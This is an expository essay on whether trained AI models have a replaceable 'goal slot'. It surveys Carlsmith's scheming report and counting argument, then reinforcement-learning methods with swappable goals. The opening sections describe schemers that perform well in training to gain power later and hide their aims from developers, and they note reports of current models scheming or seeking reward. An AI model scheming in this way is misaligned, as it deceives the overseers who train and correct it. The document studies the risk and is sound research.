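# The goal-slot picture: whether a trained AI model is general reasoning with a replaceable goal attached

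## Scheming and the argument that counts goals

In AI safety research, scheming means performing well in training as a means of gaining power later, for the sake of some goal of the model's own. The worry is that ordinary training could produce a scheming model without anyone intending it, and that developers would have trouble noticing, because a schemer behaves well on the tests meant to expose it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the case for expecting this and put the probability at about 25%, which he describes as a gut estimate. The estimate applies to a model somewhat above human level that came out of the standard training methods of the time, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. A substantial part of his concern comes from a counting argument, which holds that a great many different goals would give a model reason to scheme, while the goals that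 would make it do well in training for other reasons are few and specific.

### What a training score leaves open

A current AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest networks have around a trillion or more. During training, the network produces an output from an input, and the output gets a score. A program then works out, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have improved the score, and adjusts it that way. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD ("stochastic" because each step uses a random sample of the training data). A large training run may repeat the step more than a million times. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. Later they usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the score is a reward for what the model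 does, such as writing a program that passes its tests or giving an answer that human raters like.

Training adjusts a network based only on its score. Two networks that produce the same outputs throughout training earn the same score, whatever computation produces them. Carlsmith's recurring example is a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. If coins were the only gold objects in training, a model that pursues coins and a model that pursues gold things in general would have identical records. They would behave differently only in a new setting, such as one where gold cupcakes are easier to get than coins. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model rewarded for collecting coins learns to pursue gold things in general.

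Reinforcement learning does not necessarily give a model the goal of getting reward. Reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in future, but the network could acquire different internal objectives, or none, as a result. Carlsmith thinks a goal close to reward is a natural guess about what training produces, since a model with that goal would score well.

### Schemers and their rivals

Carlsmith discusses only goal-directed models, meaning models that can be understood well as making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, based on a model of the world. Saying that such a model "wants" something is shorthand for this. He uses *episode* to mean, roughly, the period over which training pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. A model that ignored everything after the episode would lose no reward by doing so.

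He distinguishes four types of goal-directed model that do well in training, and compares each to an engineer who designs widgets for a company. A *training saint* wants the thing that training rewards, like an engineer who wants to make the widget the company asked for. If the developers reward the wrong thing, the saint wants the wrong thing. A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* wants something else that happened to go along with reward, like an engineer who has a slightly different widget in mind but whose work still gets good reviews. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker*, or reward seeker for short, wants the reward itself, like an engineer who wants good reviews above all. A *schemer* also seeks reward, but as a step towards something else, like an engineer who wants good reviews in order to get a raise and buy a house.

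In the coin example all four collect coins during training. The differences appear when circumstances change while the reward still goes to coins.

| Type of model | What it wants | If gold cupcakes are easier to get | If it could set its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | Goes on collecting coins | Goes on collecting coins |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Gold things in this episode | Takes the cupcakes | Goes on collecting gold things |
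| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Goes on collecting coins | Sets the reward as high as it can |
| Schemer | Something beyond the episode, such as paperclips | Goes on collecting coins | Probably declines, to keep its cover |

The last column shows why Carlsmith finds schemers the most frightening of the four. Developers can expose a reward seeker by openly offering it reward for bad behaviour, but a schemer has a reason to refuse the offer.

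A model needs three things before it can scheme. It has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It needs a goal that extends beyond the episode. And it has to conclude that scoring well now will bring power later, either to itself or to other AIs. The usual reason for concluding this is that SGD alters a model that scores badly, perhaps including its goals, so a model that wants to keep its goals should score well until nobody can alter it. Carlsmith uses an example from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which developers train an imaginary robot to go to place A although it wants to reach place B. The robot goes to A during training, then goes to B once its weights are fixed. It is uncertain whether this strategy would work, because SGD keeps adjusting even a model that is trying its best, and those adjustments may change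 its goals anyway.

In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no case in which scheming had arisen naturally. Two years later, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris cited Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes in general but does so for the sake of animal welfare in certain contexts. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations that includes reward seeking. The same piece describes fitness-seekers as safer than classic schemers in many ways. It therefore matters which type further training will tend to produce, and because the types can look alike in training, people have turned to theoretical arguments to predict this.

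### The counting argument

The best known of these arguments compares how many goals fit each type. As Carlsmith sets it out, it has two premises and draws two conclusions from them:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In the coin example it must want coins in this episode, or something that tracks coins very closely, or reward in this episode.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. It might want as many paperclips as possible for the rest of time, or staples, or happiness. Each of these goals is easier to achieve with power, so each gives the model a reason to score well now, provided that scoring well really is a good route to power.
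3. In this sense, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, then, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

"More" is loose here because the space of possible goals looks infinite, so a strict comparison would need a measure of how much of it each type fills. Carlsmith treats the count as a stand-in for such a measure. He adds that a real computer can represent only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so a literal count is possible in principle.

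The goal count descends from an older argument that AI will probably turn out misaligned because good goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals. The older argument has a well-known weakness, which is that it treats training as if it picked goals at random. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories reliably build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The goal count partly corrects for this by excluding every model that would score badly, since we know training selects against those. According to the argument, most of the remaining models are schemers.

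Carlsmith calls the direct step from the third line to the fourth the *strict* counting argument, and he does not rely on it. The step would be sound if SGD were equally likely to produce any high-scoring model, but he sees no good reason to think it is. The types differ in ways that could affect training. For instance, a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out that it should go along with training.

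One might reply that since we don't know which models SGD favours, we should treat them all as equally likely. Carlsmith answers with the example of Bob, who is going out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Spreading our guesses evenly over restaurants makes Chinese food ten times as likely as Mexican, while spreading them evenly over cuisines makes the two equally likely. Bob, like most people, chooses by cuisine, so the number of restaurants is only weak evidence of what he will eat. It is some evidence because a cuisine with more restaurants has a better chance of including an outstanding one. Similarly, if training tends to favour or disfavour schemers as a class, the number of goals within the class may hardly matter.

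Carlsmith also calculates how quickly selection can overcome a count. He assumes that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal that does well in training, a made-up ratio, and that one step of SGD can rule out half of the goals still in play. After 100 steps the advantage is gone, because 2<sup>100</sup> × (1/2)<sup>100</sup> = 1, and 100 steps is very little in a run of a million. But the halvings have to remove schemers in particular, and SGD has nothing to correct in a schemer that earns full reward and has no other disadvantage. The dispute is then about whether training pushes against schemers at all, rather than how large the count is. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly does, because scheming takes extra reasoning.

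Carlsmith does give weight to a *hazy* version of the counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless there is a strong further reason to think training would avoid them all. This yields no particular probability, but it still relies partly on how many goals could lead to scheming. He contrasts scheming with the possibility that a model plays along with its training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. Nobody gives that possibility much weight, because it depends on one peculiar goal, whereas scheming can start from almost any. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he suspects that he finds it persuasive partly because he has spent so much time among people who take scheming seriously.

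Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reject the counting argument outright. Mallen and Shlegeris still list the sheer number of long-term goals as a reason to expect schemers rather than fitness-seekers. A reader of their post objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they start from the network's prior, meaning the kinds of computation a network tends towards apart from what the reward selects.

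### What the count holds fixed

One step in the argument comes before any of these disputes. The second premise lists goals, such as paperclips, staples and happiness, but SGD produces whole networks, each with its own knowledge, habits and ways of working things out. The list of goals gives us a list of models only if every goal on it could belong to a model that is otherwise the same. The paperclip model must know what the coin model knows, plan as well as it does, be just as good at finding coins, and differ only in its goal.

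Carlsmith spells out this supposition in a part of his report that he also published separately as *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. He says that talk about AI goals tends to divide a model into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine is the model's picture of the world, its capacity to reason about means and ends, and its other capabilities. People who compare schemers with training saints generally hold the engine roughly constant. They imagine SGD changing a model's goal by replacing the content of the slot, after which the same engine runs smoothly towards the new objective. Hubinger makes the assumption explicit when he compares the model types by the length of the program each would need, with only the goal varying.

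Carlsmith introduces the picture to question it. He calls how far the division matches the real structure of a network "a very open question", and he thinks it quite likely that goals in real models are to some extent mixed up with skills, habits and beliefs. If so, SGD could not replace a goal about coins with one about paperclips and leave the rest of the model alone. It might have to rebuild much of what made the model good at its task, and the result might score worse or be too far from any model that training would reach. Some of the goals in the count would then belong only to models that SGD was never likely to produce. This problem affects both the hazy and the strict versions of the argument, because being able to name a goal doesn't show that training could produce a schemer with that goal.

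None of this would make scheming impossible, since people plot for power even though their goals are mixed up with their habits and feelings. But it is unclear whether we can learn much from a long list of conceivable goals about the models that training will produce. That depends on what a network would have to be like to have a goal slot, whether training produces such networks, and, if it doesn't, how much evidence the count still provides.

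## What it would mean for a model to have a goal slot

Carlsmith's division of a model into a goal slot and an engine combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. Taken separately, they are:

1. An identifiable part of the model holds its goal.
2. That part can hold many different goals.
3. Changing what the part holds redirects the model's behaviour coherently towards the new goal, including in situations the model has never met.
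4. The engine works about equally well for each goal.
5. The engine does not have to change when the goal does.

The part in condition 1 could be a single region of the network, or a pattern spread over many weights or activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input), as long as someone could in principle find it and change it without changing everything else. Condition 3 separates a goal from a record of one, such as the destination written in a ship's log, which can be rewritten without changing the ship's course.

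A system can meet either condition 4 or condition 5 without meeting the other. A lawyer who retrains as a doctor may become just as good at the new job, but only after years of study. Route-finding software full of shortcuts for cars will run unchanged for a cyclist, but it will find worse routes.

### A thermostat, a route planner and an employee

Three familiar systems meet different combinations of the conditions.

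| Condition | Thermostat | Route planner | Employee with a new assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A part holds the goal | Yes, the temperature setting | Yes, the destination field | Unclear, since nobody can point to it in the brain |
| 2. It can hold many goals | Only temperatures | Any place on the map | Almost any task someone can describe |
| 3. Changing it redirects behaviour | Yes, in ordinary rooms | Yes, from any starting point on the map | Usually, even when surprises come up |
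| 4. Equal competence for each goal | Within the heater's power | Where the map is equally good | No |
| 5. The engine stays the same | Yes | Yes | Partly, since new work often takes learning |

The thermostat does well on most rows but has nothing like the slot in Carlsmith's picture, because its setting accepts only a temperature. The goal count depends on there being a part that could hold coins, paperclips, staples or happiness. Even the thermostat's control of temperature is fragile, since a lamp placed under the sensor leaves the rest of the room cold.

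The route planner comes much closer. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) describes the general design behind it: a world model predicts what each plan would lead to, a reward function ranks the results, and a planner picks the plan with the best result. An engineer can replace any of the three without changing the other two. But a program trained only to reach one depot might have learned just which way to turn at each junction. It would contain no destination to edit, so someone who wanted to go to the airport would have to retrain it.

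An email from a manager can change what the employee is working on within minutes, although nobody knows where in the brain the assignment is stored. The employee has greater range and flexibility than the route planner, but isn't equally competent at every task. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who plans to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other doesn't care about animals and loves the work itself. The advocate would probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because compassion affects what a person notices and how firmly they push an animal into a cage. Carlsmith acknowledges that plenty of people perform well at work they dislike, such as spies inside governments they despise. The example shows only that we can't assume equal competence when values and abilities mix.

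An assignment is also a fairly shallow change. The employee takes it on because of more lasting wants, such as keeping the job, which are much harder to replace. Carlsmith asks us to picture a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. He thinks a tiny change to the strengths of the connections in the man's brain couldn't make the man care above all about the distant future, and he doubts that humans have a separable goal slot at all.

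### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith calls goal-directedness *clean* when a model's thinking divides into a goal and an engine. He calls it *messy* when it arises from a mix of heuristics (rules of thumb), impulses and desires that each respond to particular circumstances. In a messy system, it is hard to say where a final goal ends and a subgoal, a skill or a belief begins. He regards these as the ends of a spectrum and says the distinction isn't fully clear to him. One difficulty is that even the cleanest planner consists of small computations with no goals of their own, so the same system can look messy when examined in detail and clean when viewed as a whole.

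Carlsmith illustrates the spectrum with the word "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp known for repeating a fixed nesting routine when someone disturbs it. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal but runs on brittle rules, which stop serving the goal when circumstances change a little. Carlsmith places AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, partway along the spectrum. It adapts to some kinds of variety in ways that reliably help it win, but it is brittle in other respects.

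He considers sphex-ishness and messiness closely related, but a system can have one without the other. The thermostat is easy to fool even though its structure is very clean, and he notes that a person on autopilot may be following a habit that adapts well to circumstances. Flexible behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that a system keeps its goal separate from everything else.

Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can usually reason about how to do an arbitrary task once it is described to them, and they often do a decent job the first time. Carlsmith takes this to show that people have some kind of reusable engine for working out how to achieve goals, and he expects AIs that match humans across many tasks to have one too. But people also do many things without consulting any goal. They reach for a cookie because they walked past the jar. Therapists and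 chief executives rely on instinct and taste, and someone may follow the rule that honesty is the best policy without calculating whether it serves their goals.

Where a mind falls on the spectrum depends partly on what it has to do. Explicit reasoning is more useful in varied surroundings, while heuristics are more useful when a mind must act quickly in a narrow range of situations. A trader with the right instincts for the bond market will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail with cryptocurrencies. Any real mind has limited resources and experience, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to remain sphex-ish to some extent.

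How well a model fits the goal-slot picture can also change over time. Carlsmith describes a model that training has given various vaguely coin-related habits and desires. The model later reflects on them and decides that it really wants as many coins as possible, for all time. Some people have reached very long-term goals in a similar way through moral philosophy, but Carlsmith is reluctant to treat them as a guide to AI, since many people do demanding work without ever organising their desires like this.

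One can also argue that scheming requires cleaner goal-directedness than other ways of doing well in training. An assistant can earn much of its reward through habits of helpfulness and honesty, but a schemer needs those habits to depend on its calculation that good behaviour leads to power, and it must be ready to drop them when the time comes. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this argument but doesn't press it.

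### Four neighbouring ideas

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though people sometimes treat it as a claim that minds have goal slots. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. An AI could be brilliant in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

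The thesis is about which minds are possible. It could be true even if each goal required a different kind of mind, with its own reasoning system built from scratch, so it doesn't imply that any particular system meets any of the five conditions. Bostrom adds that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a goal of our choosing. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also argues only that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and doesn't try to show that one agent's goals could vary freely. He does describe a design with a goal slot, in which programmers write in a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) and could replace it with another. But he points out that neural networks and humans don't work like that, and he uses other arguments to support the thesis for them.

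Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that some agent designs suit some goals better than others. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to rework this design to care about making diamonds in the outside world.

The article also describes a strong form of the thesis, which sounds like condition 4 but only compares agents that could exist. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. Working out how to make a great many paperclips would pose no special intellectual difficulty for us. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face no extra difficulty either, and could be at least as good at making them. It doesn't follow that an agent we already have would work equally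 well if we gave it a different goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* conflates the two claims when it presents the thesis as the claim that goals and intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart". Its objection that many current systems are not so neatly divided counts against a goal slot in those systems, but not against Bostrom's thesis.

The mesa-objective is more like a goal slot. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching. Most networks that classify images aren't optimizers either. If training produces a network that does run such a search, the objective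 it uses is called its mesa-objective; otherwise the network has none. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because this optimization happens one level below the training process.

A network with a mesa-objective meets condition 1 more or less by definition. It should also largely meet condition 3, because the search selects actions by that objective, although Hubinger and colleagues say more study is needed on whether search is enough to make a system's objectives coherent. A network can fit the definition without meeting the other three conditions. In one of their examples, a model learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red, so it might be pursuing doors or red things. Suppose it searches for red things. The search might work only for colours, so that nobody could set it to look for doors, or it might rely on knowledge of where red things tend to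 be, which wouldn't help it find anything else. In either case, the model would have a mesa-objective but no goal slot. The thermostat, by contrast, has a setting that anyone can change but does no search.

A task typed into a language model's prompt looks even more like the content of a slot. The text has a definite location, can describe almost any task, and usually redirects the model at once, though the model is still better at some tasks than others. The weights stay the same whatever the task, which seems to satisfy condition 5, but quite different parts of the network might be used for tax advice and for poetry.

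But the goal count concerns the reason a model does its tasks. A training saint, a reward seeker and a schemer would all do the typed task during training, and a new prompt would give each of them a new task without changing its goal. The prompt corresponds to the employee's assignment, and the goal to the employee's reasons for working. Carlsmith accepts that the most important AIs might be agents that get their goals mainly from users' instructions, but he thinks his analysis still applies if developers train such an agent as a whole. The prompt may also not be the only influence on the model's behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues told a model to reach a goal square in a grid, and it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games.

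Finally, one can call a system goal-directed because treating it that way predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Armstrong uses a similar informal test: if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever situation it starts from, ice cream is presumably among its goals. Such a description implies nothing about the five conditions, because it isn't about the system's parts. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that nobody can tell from behaviour in training whether a network has an internal objective or just a collection of heuristics. He and his co-authors therefore defined optimizers by their internal workings. He argued that we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

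### Defining goals by behaviour or by mechanism

To test the conditions, we need a way to tell what goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that we can't determine this objectively from either the system's behaviour or its internal workings.

The main behavioural definition that Rajcic and Søgaard examine comes from Matt MacDermott and colleagues. It counts a system as directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is trying to maximise that outcome. A mouse in a grid that always takes the best route to the cheese scores high, and a mouse that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard then alter the grid. If it contains no cheese, no route is better than random wandering for getting cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs,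 every move is optimal for reaching the black hole, so random running looks the same as seeking it.

They think researchers could fix these problems fairly easily. MacDermott and colleagues already assign a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. Another approach measures what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve.

It is harder to say how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to its hunger. All of these fit what the mouse did, and further tests can rule out some but always leave finer distinctions unresolved. Carlsmith's coins and cupcakes raise the same problem. This problem matters for condition 3, since we can't say that a change has redirected a model towards a new goal without saying what the new goal is.

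Behavior is even harder to interpret when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse could be bluffing or could have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, we have to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Goals are also hard to detect by examining a system's internals. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. A system's goal may also depend partly on its environment. A mouse could learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow", and it would count as a cheese-seeker because the yellow things around it happen to be cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite neuroscience research suggesting that mice can track their progress through a task without representing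 the goal itself. A network that worked this way would fail condition 1 while behaving as if it had a goal.

To support their case, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

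This is weak evidence against goal slots. The networks only sorted points into groups and had no plans to search through, so they had no goals by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Condition 1 also requires only that each network hold its goal somewhere, whereas a detector can work on 1,000 separately trained networks only if they all hold their goals in a similar form.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. They accept that such measures can be useful, but would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations. Their argument is weaker against the five conditions than against a general score for goal-directedness, because researchers can test the conditions by changing one part of a network and comparing the network's behaviour before and after in many situations.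 The result will depend on which situations they try, but it will show what that part does.

Arghal and colleagues combine both approaches. As their model moved through the grid, they used probes (small classifiers that read information from a network's activations) to reconstruct its internal map of the grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. These moves may therefore reflect errors in the map, though from behaviour alone they would look like lapses in pursuing the goal. The probes also placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average. The researchers then made a preliminary attempt to move the goal by editing the activations. Editing a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the goal's location, had no effect on the model's actions. The actions changed only when the researchers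 edited every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the model's answer.

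## Systems built with a replaceable goal, and what that costs

Engineers have deliberately built goal slots into systems in several ways. We can compare these systems with Carlsmith's picture. They also show how much a system has to learn before anyone can change its goal without changing the rest of the system.

### Planning with a world model

The simplest design, used in the route planner described earlier, combines a world model, a reward function and a search for the best plan. In a warehouse robot built this way, the world model predicts the situation that will follow from a given situation and action. The reward function scores each situation, and the search picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total score.

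The parts are easy to swap because they exchange so little information. The world model never receives a reward, so it makes the same predictions whether the robot is supposed to stack boxes or knock them over. The search procedure works with reward totals and would run unchanged if a different reward function produced them. If someone rewrites the reward function, the robot immediately plans for the new goal, provided the world model covers what that goal depends on. If the model tracks where boxes are but not how warm they are, the robot can't plan to keep the ice cream inside them frozen.

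A robot like this is a *model-based* agent, because it chooses actions by predicting their consequences. A *model-free* agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward, without making these predictions. It may learn a policy, which maps situations directly to actions, or a value for each action, which is the total reward it can expect after taking that action. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 two steps away has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

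Suppose a model-free agent has learned to fetch coffee and stops after its first pick-up. It is standing in a corridor, with coffee two steps to its left and the mail one step to its right. It stores a value of 0.81 for going left and 0 for going right. If its owner now wants the mail, these values don't help, because the value for going right reflects only the absence of coffee there. Reversing their signs would send the agent right, but only to get away from the coffee. The agent has no goal to edit, and nothing it has stored would help it pursue a different one.

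### Successor features

A method called successor features keeps the information that the coffee agent discarded, and still avoids planning. Peter Dayan proposed the original version in 1993, describing each state by how often an agent would later visit every other state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea from states to features, which can be anything measurable that a reward might depend on.

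In the corridor, the features are coffee and mail. For each action, the agent stores a list, ψ (psi), of the discounted amount of each feature it expects to collect. Going left leads to coffee in two steps and no mail, so ψ(left) = (0.81, 0). Going right leads to mail in one step and no coffee, so ψ(right) = (0, 0.9). (Barreto and colleagues start discounting one step later, which changes the numbers but not the choices.) The goal is a separate list of weights, w, giving the worth of each feature. To find an action's value, Q, the agent multiplies each entry of ψ by the matching weight and adds the results, written Q = ψ·w.

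| Goal w (coffee, mail) | Value of going left | Value of going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.81 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.81 | 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Left |
| (0, 1) | 0.81 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Right |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.81 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.81 | 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Left |

The agent's knowledge of the corridor is the same in every row, and only two numbers change. The method works because the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features. The weights stay fixed during a run, so the agent can total the features in advance and apply the weights at the end. Barreto and colleagues compare the weights w to the tastes of an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, or to the prices a factory faces while its production line stays the same.

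This slot accepts only goals that the features can express. If there is also a water cooler in the corridor, no choice of w will send the agent to it deliberately, because ψ has no entry for water. No weighting can express "coffee or mail, but not both" either, because in a weighted sum, getting one item can't change the value of the other. Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward can itself be included as a feature, but then it has to be on the list before the agent learns ψ. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions and then did well on eight new ones. Its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had in effect listed the test goals beforehand. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), loosens this limit by proving that some performance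 guarantees hold even for goals that no weighting expresses exactly.

A less obvious difficulty is that ψ depends on what the agent will do after its next action. A new goal often requires different behavior, but the stored predictions describe the old behavior. The numbers in the table assume that the agent stops after one pick-up. Suppose it can instead walk the three steps to the other item. If it goes left first, it gets coffee after two steps and mail after five, so ψ(left) becomes (0.81, 0.59). If it goes right first, it gets mail after one step and coffee after four, so ψ(right) becomes (0.66, 0.9). With w = (1, 0.5), the values are now about 1.105 for left and 1.106 for right, so right is narrowly better. An agent using the old ψ would still go left, although the corridor and the weights are the same.

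Barreto and colleagues deal with this by keeping several policies, each with its own ψ. When a new goal arrives, the agent evaluates every stored policy against it and takes the action that looks best under any of them. They prove that the result is at least as good as each stored policy, apart from errors in the estimates. They also prove a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible behaviour, and this limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on. With a discount of 0.9 and features of maximum size 1, the formula multiplies that distance by at least 20, so the guarantee is weak unless the new goal is very close to an old one. The method does not guarantee equal competence for every goal, which is the fourth condition for a goal slot.

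### One representation for every reward

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations, a method meant to avoid both the hand-picked features and the small stock of policies. The agent first explores without any reward, then learns two functions from that experience. The backward function, B, turns every situation and action into a list of numbers, around 100 of them in some experiments. The forward function, F, takes the current situation, a possible action and a goal code z, and returns a list of the same length. Training adjusts both functions until the dot product of their lists, F·B, predicts how much discounted time an agent pursuing z would spend in any future situation, relative to how common that situation is in the training data.

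When someone supplies a reward, the agent averages the B-lists of situations it has seen, weighting each list by that situation's reward. This average is the code z for the new goal. The agent then takes the action with the highest F·z. It does no planning, and its weights don't change.

People can combine goals by adding and subtracting their codes. Touati and Ollivier subtracted the codes for forbidden places from the code for a target, and the agent reached the target while avoiding those places, including in a version of Ms. Pac-Man. When they added the codes for two targets, the agent went to the nearer one. An agent trained only to reach whichever target it was given would have needed more training to do either task.

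The code z is one of the closest things to a real goal slot that anyone has built. It has a definite location and accepts a very wide range of goals, and changing it redirects the network without changing the weights. Touati and Ollivier proved that with perfect training the agent would behave optimally for any reward. In practice, a short code loses information, and if a reward has no correlation with B, the agent treats it as zero. Short codes also make goals less precise. In a small maze, an agent with 25-number codes often stopped right next to its target instead of on it.

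More recent work suggests that the promise of "all rewards" is harder to keep. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of situation and action, which is infinitely many for a robot that moves smoothly. With any fewer, the agent's estimates for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. Training is also circular, because F has to predict the behaviour of a policy that F itself defines. On a toy problem with three states and three actions, the method had not settled on the right answer after 100,000 training steps.

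Zheng and colleagues also tried a less ambitious method, which predicts the future only for the behaviour already in the training data and then makes one round of improvement for each new goal. It scored 24% higher on average across ten groups of tasks, though the gains were uneven. The score rose from 246 to 645 on a simulated four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged one. An agent that tries to learn the right behaviour for every goal can therefore do worse on many of them than one that prepares less thoroughly.

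Other goals are out of reach because they are not totals of reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes a case in which the best policy is to choose evenly at random, and the standard method may fail to find it. The paper extends the method to a broader class of goals.

Researchers now use these representations to control humanoid robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) presents a controller that can follow a new reward or imitate a movement without retraining. But *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) found that this controller could not be given a reward for tasks involving a cube, a door and a shutter. Its backward function receives only the positions and movements of the robot's own joints and body, so it cannot express a reward for an open door, just as a reward for water could not be expressed in the corridor. *I-BFM* (2026)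 solves much of this problem by also learning how objects move and when the robot touches them. This added knowledge of the world lets the same slot accept goals about objects. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception of the ground, so that the goal code sets what the robot should do and the policy adapts its movements to the terrain.

### Why separation is expensive

All these systems learn a great deal that their current goal doesn't need. Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that this is a general problem for an AI that can switch between arbitrary goals while running, as a goal slot requires.

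The planner repeats its search at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Many agents therefore learn an *amortised policy*, a direct mapping from situations to actions that replaces planning at run time. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the computation needed to work out what to do is done once, in training, and spread over all the later decisions. The agent becomes less flexible, since a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another.

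According to Millidge, an agent can save even more by narrowing what it knows. If it trains end to end on a single reward, it tends to learn only what matters for that reward, and it can't recover the rest later. An agent that keeps its goal fully separate gives up these savings. It has to learn and store facts in case another goal needs them, and it can't build in shortcuts that help one task at the expense of others. In the corridor, the coffee agent needs one number per action and the successor-feature agent needs two. In a building with a thousand kinds of object, the successor-feature agent would need a thousand numbers per action, and 999 of them would go unused when the goal was coffee.

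Millidge places full separation at one end of a trade-off, with people and current deep-learning systems somewhere in the middle, so he doesn't rule it out. The outcome depends on how quickly the disadvantages grow with flexibility at the level of ability we care about, and he leaves that open.

Sun, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured one drawback of this design in *INTACT*. They trained models for four simulated control tasks, such as pushing a block into the position shown in a picture, and then ran the same models in different ways. When a model searched 9,000 candidate plans, each decision took 1,650 milliseconds and about 81% of attempts succeeded. When it went directly from the picture to a plan, each decision took less than 5 milliseconds and about 96% of attempts succeeded. Letting it check 384 plans close to its first one raised success by another percentage point but took 203 milliseconds.

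Search was clearly slower here, and no more accurate. The fast, amortised policy still takes a picture of the goal as an input, so anyone can redirect it by showing it a different picture. Millidge's contrast between a flexible planner and an inflexible policy therefore leaves out a common middle case, a policy that has learned to act quickly on many different goals. The range of goals is still limited, since every goal in these experiments was a scene from an environment the model had trained in.

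### Whether expensive means unlearned

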